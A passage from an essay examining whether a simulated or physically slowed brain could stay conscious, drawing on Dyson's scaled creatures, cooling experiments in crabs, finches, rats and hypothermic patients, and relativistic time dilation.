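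A programmer could simulate a cold brain by lowering the simulated temperature from 37 to 27 °C. This would change each rate constant by its own factor, and so change F, the rule that takes the simulation from one state to the next. The simulated brain would then go through different states, and the person might stop talking. Slowing the computer, or chilling its processors without breaking them, does not change F.

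This answers the slow-fire objection, but it shows only that a slow simulation keeps the pattern of a fire or a brain. A simulated fire doesn't warm anybody, and perhaps a simulated brain isn't conscious either, but that doubt, like the one about living cells, applies at any speed. Anyone who accepts that a fast simulation is conscious but denies that a slow one is has to explain why it should matter how many real-world seconds a step takes when all the ratios inside the brain are the same.

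### Biological clocks

People use the phrase "biological clock" for several different things, only some of which are clocks outside the organism. So the fact that living things have biological clocks may not show that they keep real time.

Daylight is an external clock. Most animals and plants have circadian rhythms, daily cycles in things like sleep, body temperature and hormone levels, and daylight keeps resetting these cycles to match the sun. A person who lives in constant dim light still sleeps and wakes in a cycle of roughly 24 hours, but the cycle gradually drifts out of step with the day outside.

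The cycle continues in dim light because the body has an internal pacemaker. In mammals, the main one is a small group of cells deep in the brain. Certain genes in these cells make proteins that build up over several hours and then switch the same genes off. As the proteins break down, the genes switch on again. The heart has a much faster pacemaker, whose cells let charged particles leak across their membranes until the voltage reaches a threshold and triggers a beat. Each cycle lasts as long as its reactions take, without a separate clock to time it.

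Temperature is a rate-setting condition, meaning that it affects how fast processes run but does not act as a clock. A brain needs to be warm, but it does not need an outside signal that marks off milliseconds.

The length of circadian cycles changes very little with temperature, so their Q10 is close to 1. Biologists call this temperature compensation. If all the reactions in the circadian pacemaker had a Q10 of 2, a lizard's daily cycle would stretch from 24 hours to 48 when its body cooled by ten degrees, and would be useless for anticipating sunrise.

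They have not settled exactly how it works. One explanation is that some of the reactions shorten the cycle when they speed up while others lengthen it, so that the effects of a change in temperature roughly cancel. In an invented example, the length of the cycle might be:

cycle length = C × b ÷ a²

Here a is the rate of a reaction that moves the cycle along, b is the rate of one that holds it back, and C is a constant. If cooling reduces a to 60 per cent of its old value and b to 36 per cent, the cycle still takes 24 hours, because b ÷ a² is unchanged (0.36 ÷ 0.6² = 1).

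However, this mechanism would not protect the pacemaker from uniform slowing. If both a and b fell to 60 per cent, the cycle would take 40 hours. Any cycle made up entirely of reactions, however complicated, takes twice as long if every rate halves. This kind of compensation works only because cooling changes the reactions by different amounts.

A body clock keeps nearly the same period when cooled, but a slow computer slows it along with everything else in the simulation. At a slowdown factor of 1,000, a simulated person's circadian cycle takes 1,000 real days, but so does the simulated day, and the person wakes at dawn as usual. The cycle would be disrupted only if engineers connected the simulated eyes to real daylight. The sun would then rise every 86 simulated seconds, far too often for the body clock to follow.

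### Dyson's slow creatures

A computer can slow a simulated brain uniformly, but it is harder to see how anyone could do that to a living thing. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could survive forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He proposed that living things could make their limited supply of energy last longer by becoming colder and slower.

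Dyson began by asking whether consciousness depends on the particular matter in a brain or only on its structure. He admitted that nobody knew, and assumed as a working hypothesis that structure was enough. He then imagined copying a creature, one quantum state at a time, so that the copy satisfies the equation:

H′ = λ U H U⁻¹

H is the original creature's Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for its energy, which in quantum mechanics determines how the creature changes over time. H′ is the copy's Hamiltonian. U maps each state of the original to the matching state of the copy, which may be made of quite different material. The scaling factor λ is positive, and the copy runs slower than the original if λ is less than 1.

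The reason is in the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. If the creature starts in the state ψ(0) and its Hamiltonian stays fixed, then its state after a time t is:

ψ(t) = exp(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0)

Here i is the square root of −1 and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. H and t appear only multiplied together, so multiplying H by λ has the same effect as multiplying t by λ. If the copy starts in the matching state, its later states are:

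ψ′(t) = U ψ(λt)

With λ = 1/1,000, the copy takes 1,000 seconds to reach the state that matches the original's after one second. It goes through all the intermediate matching states in the same order.

Dyson also requires the copy's surroundings to have a temperature of λT, where T is the temperature of the original's surroundings. Eyring's formula shows why every reaction then slows by the same factor, λ. The copy's energy barriers and temperature are both λ times the original's, so the exponential part of the formula does not change, while the part in front, kB T/h, becomes λ times as large. Ordinary cooling lowers the temperature but not the barriers, so cooling from 37 to 27 °C can halve the speed of a reaction. If the original lived at 37 °C, a copy that followed Dyson's rule and lived at 27 °C would run at about 97 per cent of the original's speed.

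Dyson's rule describes a series of copies of a snake, each adapted to its own temperature. He warned readers not to confuse this with a single snake getting colder. In that case, he wrote, the snake's metabolic rate varies exponentially with its temperature.

He then supposed that the copy would be alive and "subjectively identical to the original creature", with all its vital functions slowed by the same factor. It follows that the amount of time a creature experiences depends on its temperature. Dyson called this amount subjective time, u, and calculated it by adding up the creature's temperature, θ, over its life:

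u = f ∫ θ(t) dt

Dyson chose f so that a creature at 300 K has one "moment of consciousness" per second, which he estimated was about right for a human. At a steady 3 K, each moment would take 100 seconds. The creature would also need much less power, because it would have fewer moments per second and each would use less energy. Dyson put human power use at about 200 watts, so a comparable creature at 3 K could live on 0.02 watts.

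The mathematics shows only that the states match. To conclude that the experiences also match, Dyson assumed that structure is what matters. The argument from the update rule needs much the same premise, although Dyson applied it to physical creatures as well as to computers. He conceded that no experiment could test the scaling hypothesis at the time.

### Could anyone slow real matter this way?

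Nobody can lower all the energies in a real brain. The strength of a chemical bond depends on things like the charge and mass of the electron, which are the same everywhere, so a slower copy would need a material held together by weaker forces. Dyson suggested that this material might be a huge cloud of charged dust grains, like the one in a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. He did not know whether such cold systems could contain anything equivalent to nerves, muscles or eyes.

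However, physicists have built slow copies of chemical processes on a tiny scale. In *Experimental Quantum Simulation of Chemical Dynamics*, Navickas, MacDonell and colleagues (2024) trapped a single ytterbium ion with electric fields and used lasers to make it imitate molecules that had just absorbed light. They adjusted the lasers so that the ion's Hamiltonian was the molecule's multiplied by a factor of between 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, depending on the molecule. For example, one vibration of allene, a small hydrocarbon, lasts about 44 femtoseconds (quadrillionths of a second), and the matching vibration in the ion lasts about 4 milliseconds. For all three molecules tested, the ion's behaviour matched conventional calculations, apart from small errors that the team attributed to calibration and noise.

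The ion stood in for the molecules, so the molecules did not slow down. The experiment covered only two electronic states and two vibrations of each molecule, far less than copying a snake would require. But it shows that real matter can follow a scaled Hamiltonian, even when the scaling factor is about one in a hundred billion.

In anything larger, some processes will not slow down with the rest. Dyson found one such problem. As his creatures get colder, the heat they produce falls with the square of their temperature, but the most heat they can radiate into space falls with the cube. Below a certain temperature, they would produce more heat than they could get rid of. A cooled flame has the opposite problem, because its heat production falls faster than its heat loss. Dyson proposed that the creatures hibernate part of the time and keep radiating heat while they slept. He calculated that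 a society as complex as present-day humanity could then live forever on about as much energy as the sun gives off in eight hours.

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) accepted Dyson's scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument but raised several physical objections to his plan. Hibernating creatures need alarm clocks, which use energy and will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair them. Creatures with limited memory have to erase old information to make room for new, which also uses energy. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, a faint background radiation will set a minimum temperature, below which the creatures could not live without refrigerators.

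These are objections to living forever, and Krauss and Starkman put the time limits at more than 10⁵⁰ years. The objections do not rule out a creature living 1,000 times more slowly than a human for a while. A temperature limit could matter much sooner. The background radiation in space is now at nearly 3 K, so a creature that started at 300 K could slow down only about a hundredfold by Dyson's method before it needed a refrigerator.

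Krauss and Starkman also object to the scaling itself. In quantum mechanics, a finite object can have only certain energies, with gaps between them. Dyson's equation requires all the gaps to shrink by the factor λ, but in an object of fixed size they stay the same. As the object cools, its thermal energy eventually becomes small compared with the gaps, and the object can hardly radiate heat.

Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted this argument for digital systems, which store information in separate states with fixed gaps between them. Once such a system is cold enough, it can no longer process information. But a dust cloud that stored information in continuous quantities and expanded as it cooled would have no fixed gap and more and more quantum states available. Dyson concluded that Krauss and Starkman were right if life is digital and that he was right if it is analog,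 but added that they had not yet conceded. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a later work by Dyson and notes that his plan fails anyway if the expansion of the universe continues to accelerate.

The argument about energy gaps does not apply to slowing a simulated mind on an ordinary digital computer. Dyson had to weaken the forces inside his creatures because he wanted to slow their physical processes. A programmer can leave the transistors at their usual temperature and speed and make the program wait between steps.

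## Do brains stay conscious when cold slows them?

People who get cold enough become confused and then pass out, probably before most of the processes in their brains have slowed even threefold. If the slowness itself makes them pass out, a simulated mind with a slowdown factor of 1,000 has little chance of being conscious. But cold also upsets the balance between processes, and that might be enough to end consciousness.

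Animal experiments can help show which explanation is right, because some nervous systems can keep working when slowed severalfold, as long as their parts stay coordinated.

### A crab's rhythm from 7 to 23 °C

The crab *Cancer borealis* cannot keep itself warm, and in the shallows the water around it may range from 8 to 24 °C in a single summer day. A small cluster of neurons near its stomach drives the muscles that filter its food. Three groups of these neurons fire in a repeating sequence.

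For *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (2010), Tang, Goeritz and colleagues removed the stomach's nervous system from seven crabs, kept it alive in a dish and gradually warmed it from 7 to 23 °C. The neurons' firing rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each group of neurons kept firing at the same point in the cycle. For example, a neuron that began firing 40 per cent of the way through a cycle at 23 °C would still do so at 7 °C, but this would be 0.57 seconds into the cycle instead of 0.14.

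The processes behind the rhythm did not all slow by the same factor. The table gives some of the Q10s the team measured and the change each implies between 23 and 7 °C.

| Process | Q10 | Reduction from 23 to 7 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the whole rhythm | 2.32 | 3.8 times |
| Switching on of a current that delays firing | 3.00 | 5.8 times |
| Switching off of the same current | 3.78 | 8.4 times |
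| Switching on of a current that hastens firing | 3.36 | 7.0 times |
| Ease with which current crosses the membrane | 1.56 | 2.0 times |

The rhythm seems to survive because some of these changes offset one another. After its neighbours silence it, a neuron takes some time to fire again. One current lengthens this delay and another shortens it. Cold slows both currents by similar factors, so the balance between them changes little.

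Tang and colleagues used computer models to see how easily a neuron could achieve such a balance. They made 1,270 model neurons that all fired in regular bursts at 23.5 °C but differed in how much current their channels could carry. They gave the opening and closing of every channel a Q10 of 2, then lowered the temperature. Only 60.5 per cent of the models kept bursting throughout and slowed steadily. Some of the others burst faster in the cold, and some stopped bursting and fired continuously.

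Since every channel had the same Q10, this may look like evidence that even uniform slowing can break a neuron. But the models did not slow everything. The voltage across a neuron's membrane, V, roughly follows this equation:

C dV/dt = −Σ g (V − E)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and dV/dt is how fast the voltage changes. The sum adds up the currents through the different kinds of channel. For each kind, g is how easily current flows at that moment, and E is the voltage at which the flow stops. If the channels open and close half as fast but can carry as much current as before, the voltage still responds at its old speed, and the neuron may behave differently. Slowing the neuron uniformly would also require halving the maximum value of every g and the speed of everything else that changes inside the cell. The voltage would then trace the same curve in twice the time, as it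 does when a computer takes twice as long over each step.

The real rhythm has limits too. In *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) show a recording in which it broke down at 31 °C and recovered at 11 °C. They explain that spikes would keep their shape at any temperature if all the channels involved had the same Q10, but even modest differences can become significant. For example, if two processes have Q10s of 2 and 3, the ratio of their speeds changes by a factor of 1.5 over ten degrees and 2.25 over twenty. Heat speeds these processes up, so slowness can't explain the breakdown at 31 °C.

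Nobody supposes that these few neurons are conscious, but they show that a real neural circuit can run at a quarter of its speed without losing its pattern. The crab also keeps two rhythms coordinated as their speeds change. In *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, Powell, Haddad and colleagues (2021) found that the filtering rhythm and a chewing rhythm about ten times slower changed speed by similar proportions between 7 and 23 °C.

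### Slowing a bird's song

Zebra finches, whose brains normally stay warm, still sing when part of the brain is cooled, but more slowly. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, fitted ten finches with a tiny device that cooled HVC, a forebrain region involved in singing. A finch repeats a short song, or motif, that lasts between half a second and a second. Cooling lengthened the motif in every bird, by 16.9 to 44.9 per cent. Over the first 6.5 degrees of cooling, it grew by an average of 2.8 per cent per degree.

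The notes and the silences between them all lengthened, the silences slightly more. Apart from their tempo, the cooled birds' songs sounded almost normal, whereas a recording played too slowly also drops in pitch. Long and Fee suggest that neurons in HVC activate one another in a chain, and that cooling delays every link. The neurons and muscles further along the pathway respond to the chain at their usual speed.

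To check that HVC sets the pace, they also cooled RA, the region that receives its signals. The songs slowed slightly, but no more than expected from the small amount of cooling that reached HVC. So a brain can contain one slow part while the rest runs at normal speed, as long as the other parts don't act until its signals arrive. The slow chip in Chalmers's neuron-replacement story, described earlier, caused trouble because its neighbours needed its signals sooner.

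Brain temperature also affects song speed without a cooling device. Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, found that a male finch's brain warms when he sees a female, which largely explains why he sings faster to her than when he is alone.

Stronger cooling can break the pattern. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports an experiment on seven male canaries. Cooling HVC by up to about five degrees only stretched their songs, but further cooling split many of the notes into shorter pieces. A slowly run simulation of a canary would stretch the notes without splitting them, because everything that produces them would slow by the same factor.

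### Temperature and judged time

People's sense of time also changes with body temperature. Wearden, in *Origins and development of internal clock theories of time*, recounts that when the physiologist Hudson Hoagland's wife had influenza, she felt that time was passing very slowly. He repeatedly asked her to count to 60 at one number per second. The higher her temperature, the faster she counted, except at the very highest. If she reached 60 in 45 seconds, she would believe that a minute had passed, so events around her would seem to last too long.

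Hoagland published the results in 1933 and proposed that a chemical reaction in the brain drives an internal clock. He used Arrhenius's equation to calculate the reaction's activation energy from people's time judgements. His data fitted the same value as data from an earlier experiment in which Marcel François warmed people with electric currents. A later researcher obtained different values.

*Feeling the heat* (Wearden and Penton-Voak, 1995) reviewed experiments from 1927 to 1993 on body temperature and the sense of time. In almost all of them, people behaved as if subjective time ran faster when they were hotter than normal. The few studies that cooled people found that it ran slower. Most of the experiments asked people to judge or produce intervals shorter than 100 seconds, and the subjects probably counted. Wearden notes that temperature had an effect only when people knew in advance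 that they would have to judge the time, not when they were asked unexpectedly how long something had taken.

This is weak evidence for a single chemical clock, let alone for a change in the pace of consciousness. Wearden and Penton-Voak thought the most promising explanation was that temperature changes how alert or aroused people are. Heat may also affect different abilities in different ways. In *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, the volunteers who shortened a learned interval the most also showed the greatest drop in how fast they gathered evidence when they had to decide quickly. The experiment was hard work in the heat, so their attention may have slipped.

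In animals, researchers can change the temperature of one part of the brain. In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*, Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) trained rats to poke their noses into one of two holes to report whether the gap between two tones was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds. When the team cooled the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, all eleven rats chose "short" more often. The six rats whose device could also warm the striatum chose "long" more often when it did.

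This is probably because activity in the striatum moves through a regular series of patterns during the gap, and the rat judges the time from how far the activity has got. Suppose cooling makes the series take 10 per cent longer. After 1.62 seconds, the activity will have reached the pattern it normally reaches after about 1.47 seconds, and the rat will judge the gap to be short. Recordings from four other rats support this explanation, because cooling stretched the activity in their striatum and warming compressed it. However, both warming and cooling made the rats move slightly more slowly on average, so the speed of their movements did not change in the same way.

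The experiment measured which hole a rat chose, which doesn't show how long the interval felt, although the Champalimaud Foundation's press release, *The Timekeeper Within* (2023), describes neural circuits as stretching and compressing subjective time. When the team recorded neurons at different temperatures, the rats were under anaesthesia, so neural activity can stretch over time in a brain that is presumably unconscious.

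In all these experiments, the subject's internal timing changes while the clock on the wall runs at its normal speed. In a slow simulation, the simulated clock slows down too, so a simulated person counting to 60 would still finish on time by that clock.

### How quickly animals see

The flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady, also varies greatly between species. It is around 60 flashes per second for people in good light, more than 200 for some flies, and only about 15 for leatherback turtles. This difference alone doesn't show that a fly experiences several times as much in a second as a person does, or that it sees the world in slow motion.

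But flicker fusion measures temporal resolution, the shortest gap at which an animal can tell two events apart. A camera that takes 200 pictures a second captures faster movements than one that takes 60, but a minute of film from either still lasts a minute. Human temporal resolution also drops in the dark. People then rely on rods, receptor cells in the eye that stop following flicker at about a third of the rate of the cones used in daylight, but nobody thinks that their minds slow down as a result.

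The eye itself can limit how fast a movement an animal can follow, and temperature affects this limit too. Swordfish warm their eyes and brains well above the temperature of the deep water where they hunt, which lets their retinas follow much faster movements. Researchers can measure this effect in a piece of retina, which has no experiences, so the effect doesn't depend on experience speeding up.

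### What cold does to people

Body temperature is normally about 37 °C. Below about 35 °C, people begin to shiver hard, slur their words and make poor decisions. Between 32 and 28 °C they usually become drowsy and stop shivering, and below 28 °C most are unconscious. These ranges are approximate, since some people stay awake at temperatures that leave others unconscious.

The brain is still active at that point. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the combined electrical activity of many neurons through electrodes on the scalp. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that 99 to 100 per cent of patients still have a detectable EEG at 28 °C, and 75 to 88 per cent at 20 °C. Doctors had to cool patients to 12.7 °C before more than 95 per cent of them had no detectable EEG.

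These figures come from surgery in which doctors cool a patient so they can safely stop the blood flow, for example to repair the main artery from the heart. The average temperature at which the EEG falls silent varies between reports, presumably in part because doctors measure it in different places. *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system* gives an average of 17.5 °C, measured behind the nose. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* gives an average of 13.6 °C, measured in the oesophagus, with individual values from 7.2 to 23.1 °C.

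We can't tell from the surgery when cold alone would end consciousness, because the patients are under anaesthesia, which also affects the EEG. But the EEG suggests that cold does more than slow the brain. If cold only slowed it, the EEG would look like the one from before cooling, stretched out in time. Before the EEG falls silent, however, it breaks up into bursts of activity with flat stretches in between. The same systematic review reports that the measure of this flat time rises by 2.9 per cent for every degree of cooling.

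*The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* puts the safe period with a silent EEG and no blood flow at 30 to 40 minutes at most. *Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass* explains that EEG activity returns as blood flow resumes and the brain warms. In adults, the risk of confusion or a stroke afterwards rises with every extra degree of warming needed before continuous EEG activity returns. *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* reports that some patients still develop new neurological problems that doctors do not fully understand.

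Patients who recover well wake up as the same people, with memories from long before the operation. The brain must therefore store those memories in a form that can survive electrical silence, such as the strengths of its synapses. This shows that a mind can resume after a stop, but not that anyone can be conscious while the brain runs very slowly, since these patients were unconscious throughout.

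### How slow is a brain when consciousness goes?

Nobody has a single figure for the speed of a cold brain, but the Q10s of its parts allow a rough estimate. Marder and colleagues say that most of the channels that open and close in response to voltage have Q10s between 2 and 3. Some other processes are less sensitive. If a process has the same Q10 at every temperature, cooling it from 37 °C to T degrees slows it by this factor:

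slowing = Q10^((37 − T)/10)

At 28 °C, a process with a Q10 of 2 is 2^0.9, or about 1.9, times slower than normal.

| Temperature | Typical state | Q10 of 1.5 | Q10 of 2 | Q10 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 °C | Often confused | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 28 °C | Usually unconscious | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 17.5 °C | EEG silent on one average | 2.2 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| 7.2 °C | EEG silent even in the most resistant patient | 3.3 | 7.9 | 26 |

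Brains therefore usually lose consciousness when most of their channels are about two or three times slower than normal. If this reflected a minimum speed for consciousness, even the mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku, which runs up to 32 times slower than real time, would be far too slow to be conscious, whatever else anyone added to it.

But the inference fails because cooling slows some processes more than others, as the table also shows. At 28 °C, a process with a Q10 of 3 has slowed almost twice as much as one with a Q10 of 1.5. At 17.5 °C, the gap is nearly fourfold. A simulation with a slowdown factor of 1,000 has no such gap, because it slows every process by exactly that factor.

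This kind of mismatch can stop neurons from working. Charged particles constantly leak across a neuron's membrane, and pumps in the membrane move them back. Cold usually slows the pumps more than the leaks. With invented Q10s of 1.3 for the leaks and 2.5 for the pumps, cooling from 37 to 28 °C would cut the leaks to 79 per cent of normal but the pumps' capacity to 44 per cent. Once the pumps could no longer keep up with the leaks, the neuron would gradually lose the voltage it needs to fire. Cold may also make synapses release too little of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, and a cold heart pumps less blood to the brain.

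Long and Fee found that cooling can almost stop one kind of activity in a group of neurons while barely changing another, which cannot happen under uniform slowing. When they cooled the brain area RA by ten degrees in anaesthetised finches, its neurons almost stopped firing on their own, but they still produced bursts in response to signals from another area, HVC, about as often as before.

People also lose consciousness without getting cold. General anaesthetics work at normal body temperature, and dreamless sleep involves only a slight drop. Both change how neurons communicate, so a change in the pattern of brain activity can end consciousness even when the brain's chemistry runs at close to its usual speed. Cold could plausibly end consciousness by changing that pattern too. This doesn't rule out a speed threshold, because slowness might be a second way to lose consciousness.

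Some fish swim and hunt in water close to 0 °C, a temperature at which a human brain would be electrically silent. Their proteins are adapted to the cold, much as each of Dyson's imagined snakes was adapted to its own temperature. If these fish are conscious, which is disputed, then cold itself doesn't prevent consciousness. But their neurons may not be very slow, so the fish are of little use for finding out how slow a conscious brain can be.

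An ideal experiment would slow every process in a person's brain equally and test whether they stayed conscious. Cooling slows different processes by different amounts, and it can't reach the speeds in question. At 0 °C, processes with Q10s of 2 and 3 would be only about 13 and 58 times slower than normal. Slowing them a thousandfold would require cooling the brain to about −63 °C and −26 °C respectively, and it would freeze solid before reaching either temperature.

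## How does slowing a simulation differ from time dilation?

Cooling cannot slow every process in a brain by the same factor, but fast travel can, as measured by clocks that stay at home. According to special relativity, a moving clock ticks more slowly than the clocks it passes, and everything moving with it, including neurons, slows by the same factor. Physicists call this time dilation. Nobody expects astronauts to lose consciousness merely because they are moving fast, so time dilation might seem to prove that a very slow brain can be conscious.

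Time dilation doesn't prove that a slowed simulation can be conscious. It slows an astronaut's brain only by other people's clocks, whereas a slowed simulation runs slowly even by a clock attached to the computer.

### Proper time and the travelling twin

An object's proper time is the time recorded by a clock that travels with it. A simple clock shows why this can differ from the time on Earth. A flash of light bounces between two mirrors, one above the other. If the clock is on a spaceship passing Earth at 0.8 of the speed of light, the flash goes straight up and down for the crew but follows a slanting path for people on Earth, because the mirrors move sideways relative to Earth while the light travels between them.

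Everyone measures the same speed for light, so the longer path takes more time. If the flash travels 10 metres along the slant, the ship moves 8 metres meanwhile, and by Pythagoras's theorem the mirrors must be 6 metres apart (6² + 8² = 10²). The light therefore covers 10 metres by Earth's measurements but only 6 by the crew's, and the ship's clock records six-tenths as much time. For any steady speed v, with c as the speed of light:

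proper time = time on Earth × √(1 − v²/c²)

The crew's kettles and neurons must slow by the same factor as the light clock. Otherwise the crew could compare them with the clock and work out the ship's speed without looking outside, which relativity rules out for steady motion. Physicists have confirmed time dilation with muons, unstable particles that last longer in flight than at rest.

Suppose one twin stays on Earth while the other flies at 0.8 of light speed to a star 4 light years away and comes straight back. Each leg takes 5 years by the clocks on Earth and 3 by the ship's. When the twins meet again, the one who stayed has aged 10 years and the traveler 6. Both sets of clocks are correct. The twins took different paths through space and time, much as two cars can drive between the same towns by different roads and arrive with different distances on their odometers.

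### Both twins inside a computer

A simulation of both twins could have a slowdown factor of 1,000, with simulated time measured by the home twin's clock. Each step covers 0.1 ms of simulated time and takes 0.1 seconds to compute. During the voyage, each step advances the home twin's brain by 0.1 ms and the traveller's by 0.06 ms. After about 3.2 trillion steps, the traveller returns 6 years older, while the home twin is 10 years older. Outside the simulation, 10,000 years have passed.

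The traveller's 6 years are spread over the same 10,000 years of wall time, so each second of the traveller's life takes about 1,667 seconds to compute, compared with 1,000 for the twin at home. The twins would still age by 6 and 10 years if the program ran at real-time speed, which would take 10 years, or 1,000 times faster, which would take less than four days.

Time dilation inside the simulation is a relation between two simulated clocks. The program has to calculate it, so it is part of F, the rule that takes each state to the next. F contains nothing about the computer's slowness, which is a relation between simulated time and a clock outside the simulation.

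Time dilation can also be symmetric, unlike the slowing of a simulation. While the ship is coasting, each twin calculates that the other's clock is slow, and only the traveller's turn at the star breaks the symmetry. In a slow simulation, the operators find the simulated twins slow, and the twins would find the operators 1,000 times too fast if they could see into the laboratory. Gravity can produce a similar one-sided effect, because clocks near a massive body run slower than clocks far away, and observers in both places agree about which are slow. But a clock beside a person in strong gravity still keeps pace with that person's brain.

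### One person slower than the rest of the simulation

A programmer could also slow down one simulated woman and leave the rest of her world alone. Suppose the program updates her brain and body once for every ten updates of the room, and every update covers 0.1 ms of simulated time. She then lives through a tenth of a second for every second in the room. A kettle that takes three minutes to boil seems to her to take 18 seconds, and her friend's three-second sentence seems to last 0.3 seconds. If she trips and takes half a second to reach the floor, she experiences only a twentieth of a second to put out her hands.

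She would almost certainly notice. Her brain receives different input at each update than it would in a normal run, so it passes through different states, and the argument from the update rule doesn't apply to her. She may well complain that the clock on the wall is racing. Mogensen draws a similar contrast in *Welfare and Felt Duration*. If time itself passed more slowly, we would slow down with it and presumably notice nothing, but if we became aware that our own speed no longer matched that of outside events, time would naturally feel unusually fast or slow.

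The travelling twin also runs slower than most of the simulated world, but the ship's kettle and clocks slow by the same amount, so nothing on board seems odd. The twin can discover the difference only by comparing measurements with someone outside the ship.

| Case | What runs slowly | Compared with what | Can the person tell from their immediate surroundings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling twin | Everything on the ship | Clocks on Earth | No |
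| Slow computer | The whole simulation | A clock beside the computer | No |
| Person updated less often | One person's brain and body | The room around them | Yes |

Slowing the computer further would not make the woman's problem worse. At a slowdown factor of 1,000, the kettle would take 50 hours of wall time to boil, but it would still seem to her to take 18 seconds.

### Does a fast traveller prove that slowness cannot matter?

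If an astronaut travels at 0.9999995 times the speed of light, each second of their brain activity takes about 1,000 seconds by clocks on Earth, yet they stay conscious. One could argue from this that a simulated brain running 1,000 times slower than real time could be conscious too, or at least that its speed would not prevent it.

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, turned on this argument. Vasco, in *Pen & Paper Argument*, had posted an objection to computational functionalism, which imagines somebody writing out by hand the computation behind one second of your present experience. If functionalism is right, the objection runs, that second of experience would occur again, even if the writing took a thousand years. A commenter called Toby saw nothing strange in this, because a spaceship travelling close to the speed of light could stretch a moment of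 anyone's experience in the same way. (To make one second last a thousand years, the ship's speed would have to fall short of light's by only about one part in 2 × 10²¹.)

Vasco replied that a passenger on such a ship would age normally in the ship's frame of reference, that is, as measured on board. Functionalism makes the bolder prediction that a system could be conscious however slowly it ran in its own frame. Toby answered that Earth's frame is just as valid, and that in Earth's frame electrical signals do take longer to cross the passenger's brain.

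Toby is right about the frames, and this rules out any speed threshold stated in an observer's time. Some of the protons that reach Earth from space travel at 0.9999995 of light speed, and in the frame of such a proton, everyone on Earth runs 1,000 times slower than normal. If minds slowed more than 100 times in the observer's time were unconscious, we would all be conscious in our neighbours' frame and unconscious in the proton's. It is hard to believe that whether someone is in pain could depend on the choice of frame.

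In *Sentience and clock speed* (2011), a forum discussion, the user DanielLC noted that comparing minds is difficult because an AI might run faster than a human in one reference frame and slower in another. Suppose an AI on a ship moving at 0.8 times the speed of light gets through 1.2 seconds of simulated life per second of ship time. By the ship's clocks, a human on Earth gets through only 0.6 seconds of life in the same second, so the AI is twice as fast. By Earth's clocks, the AI gets through 0.72 seconds for each of the human's, so it is slower.

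But someone who believes in a threshold can avoid all this by stating it in proper time, as Mogensen explains in a note on the length of pains. Even under relativity, we can take a pain's objective duration to be the time that passed on an ideal clock the sufferer carried throughout. Observers in relative motion can disagree about how long the pain lasted, but they will all agree on how much time passed on that clock.

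Under one possible proper-time threshold, a system stops being conscious if one second of its activity takes more than 100 seconds by a clock that travels with it. One second of the astronaut's activity takes 1 second by such a clock, whatever the ship's speed, while one second of the slowed computer's simulation takes 1,000. If the computer were on the ship travelling at 0.8 of light speed, one simulated second would take 1,667 seconds by Earth's clocks but still 1,000 by a clock beside the machine. The astronaut is therefore not a counterexample to this threshold, and Vasco's reply to Toby is correct.

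Vasco also suggested that the closest real example of a brain slowed in its own frame is a cryopreserved brain, which Vasco does not think is conscious. This is poor evidence about slow brains, because a cryopreserved brain has stopped, and cooling slowed its processes by different amounts before it stopped.

A proper-time threshold is also problematic because it assumes that the relevant clock is the one beside the computer. But a clock on the wall in the simulation travels with the simulated person too, in the only world they know, and it advances one second for each second of their simulated brain activity. Relativity determines how much time passes for the computer, but not whether that is the relevant time for the simulated person.

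Mogensen faces the same choice when he asks whether a person could tell a fast run of their life from a slow one. To compare the runs, we have to decide which moments correspond. We could start identical clocks at the beginning of each run and compare the runs whenever the clocks agree. After one second, a run at the brain's pace would have covered a second of life and a run slowed by a factor of 1,000 only a millisecond, so the person's experiences would soon be quite different. Or we could match moments by how much of the life the person has lived through, and then no difference would ever appear. Mogensen is discussing how the length of an experience affects welfare, and he suspects that each way of matching assumes the answer it is meant to support. The same seems true when the question is whether speed affects consciousness.

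The clock's position could also matter. On Earth, a clock one metre higher than another gains about three nanoseconds a year because it is at a higher gravitational potential. This difference is negligible for a computer on a desk. But a machine as large as Maudlin's clockwork computer, which might fill the solar system, would have no single proper time, so a precise threshold would have to specify where in the machine the clock should be.

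### Is there a true rate of time?

We could avoid choosing a clock if time itself had a rate. Isaac Newton believed something like this. In the *Scholium*, a passage near the start of his *Principia*, he wrote that absolute time flows "equably without relation to anything external". If he was right, every process has a true speed, and a mind could be too slow in absolute terms even if every clock in the universe had slowed down with it.

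Relativity doesn't use a master time. The twins' clocks read 6 years and 10 years when they meet, and under the theory neither reading is more correct than the other. Someone could add a hidden master time to the theory, but no experiment requires it.

Gottfried Leibniz rejected absolute time long before relativity. In *Mr. Leibnitz's Third Paper*, from his correspondence with Newton's defender Samuel Clarke, he held that time is only "an Order of Successions". He took up the question of why God did not create everything a year sooner. If instants existed apart from events, God would have had no reason to start the world at one instant instead of another, and Leibniz thought nothing happens without a sufficient reason. He concluded that a world created a year sooner, with the same events in the same order, would not differ from ours.

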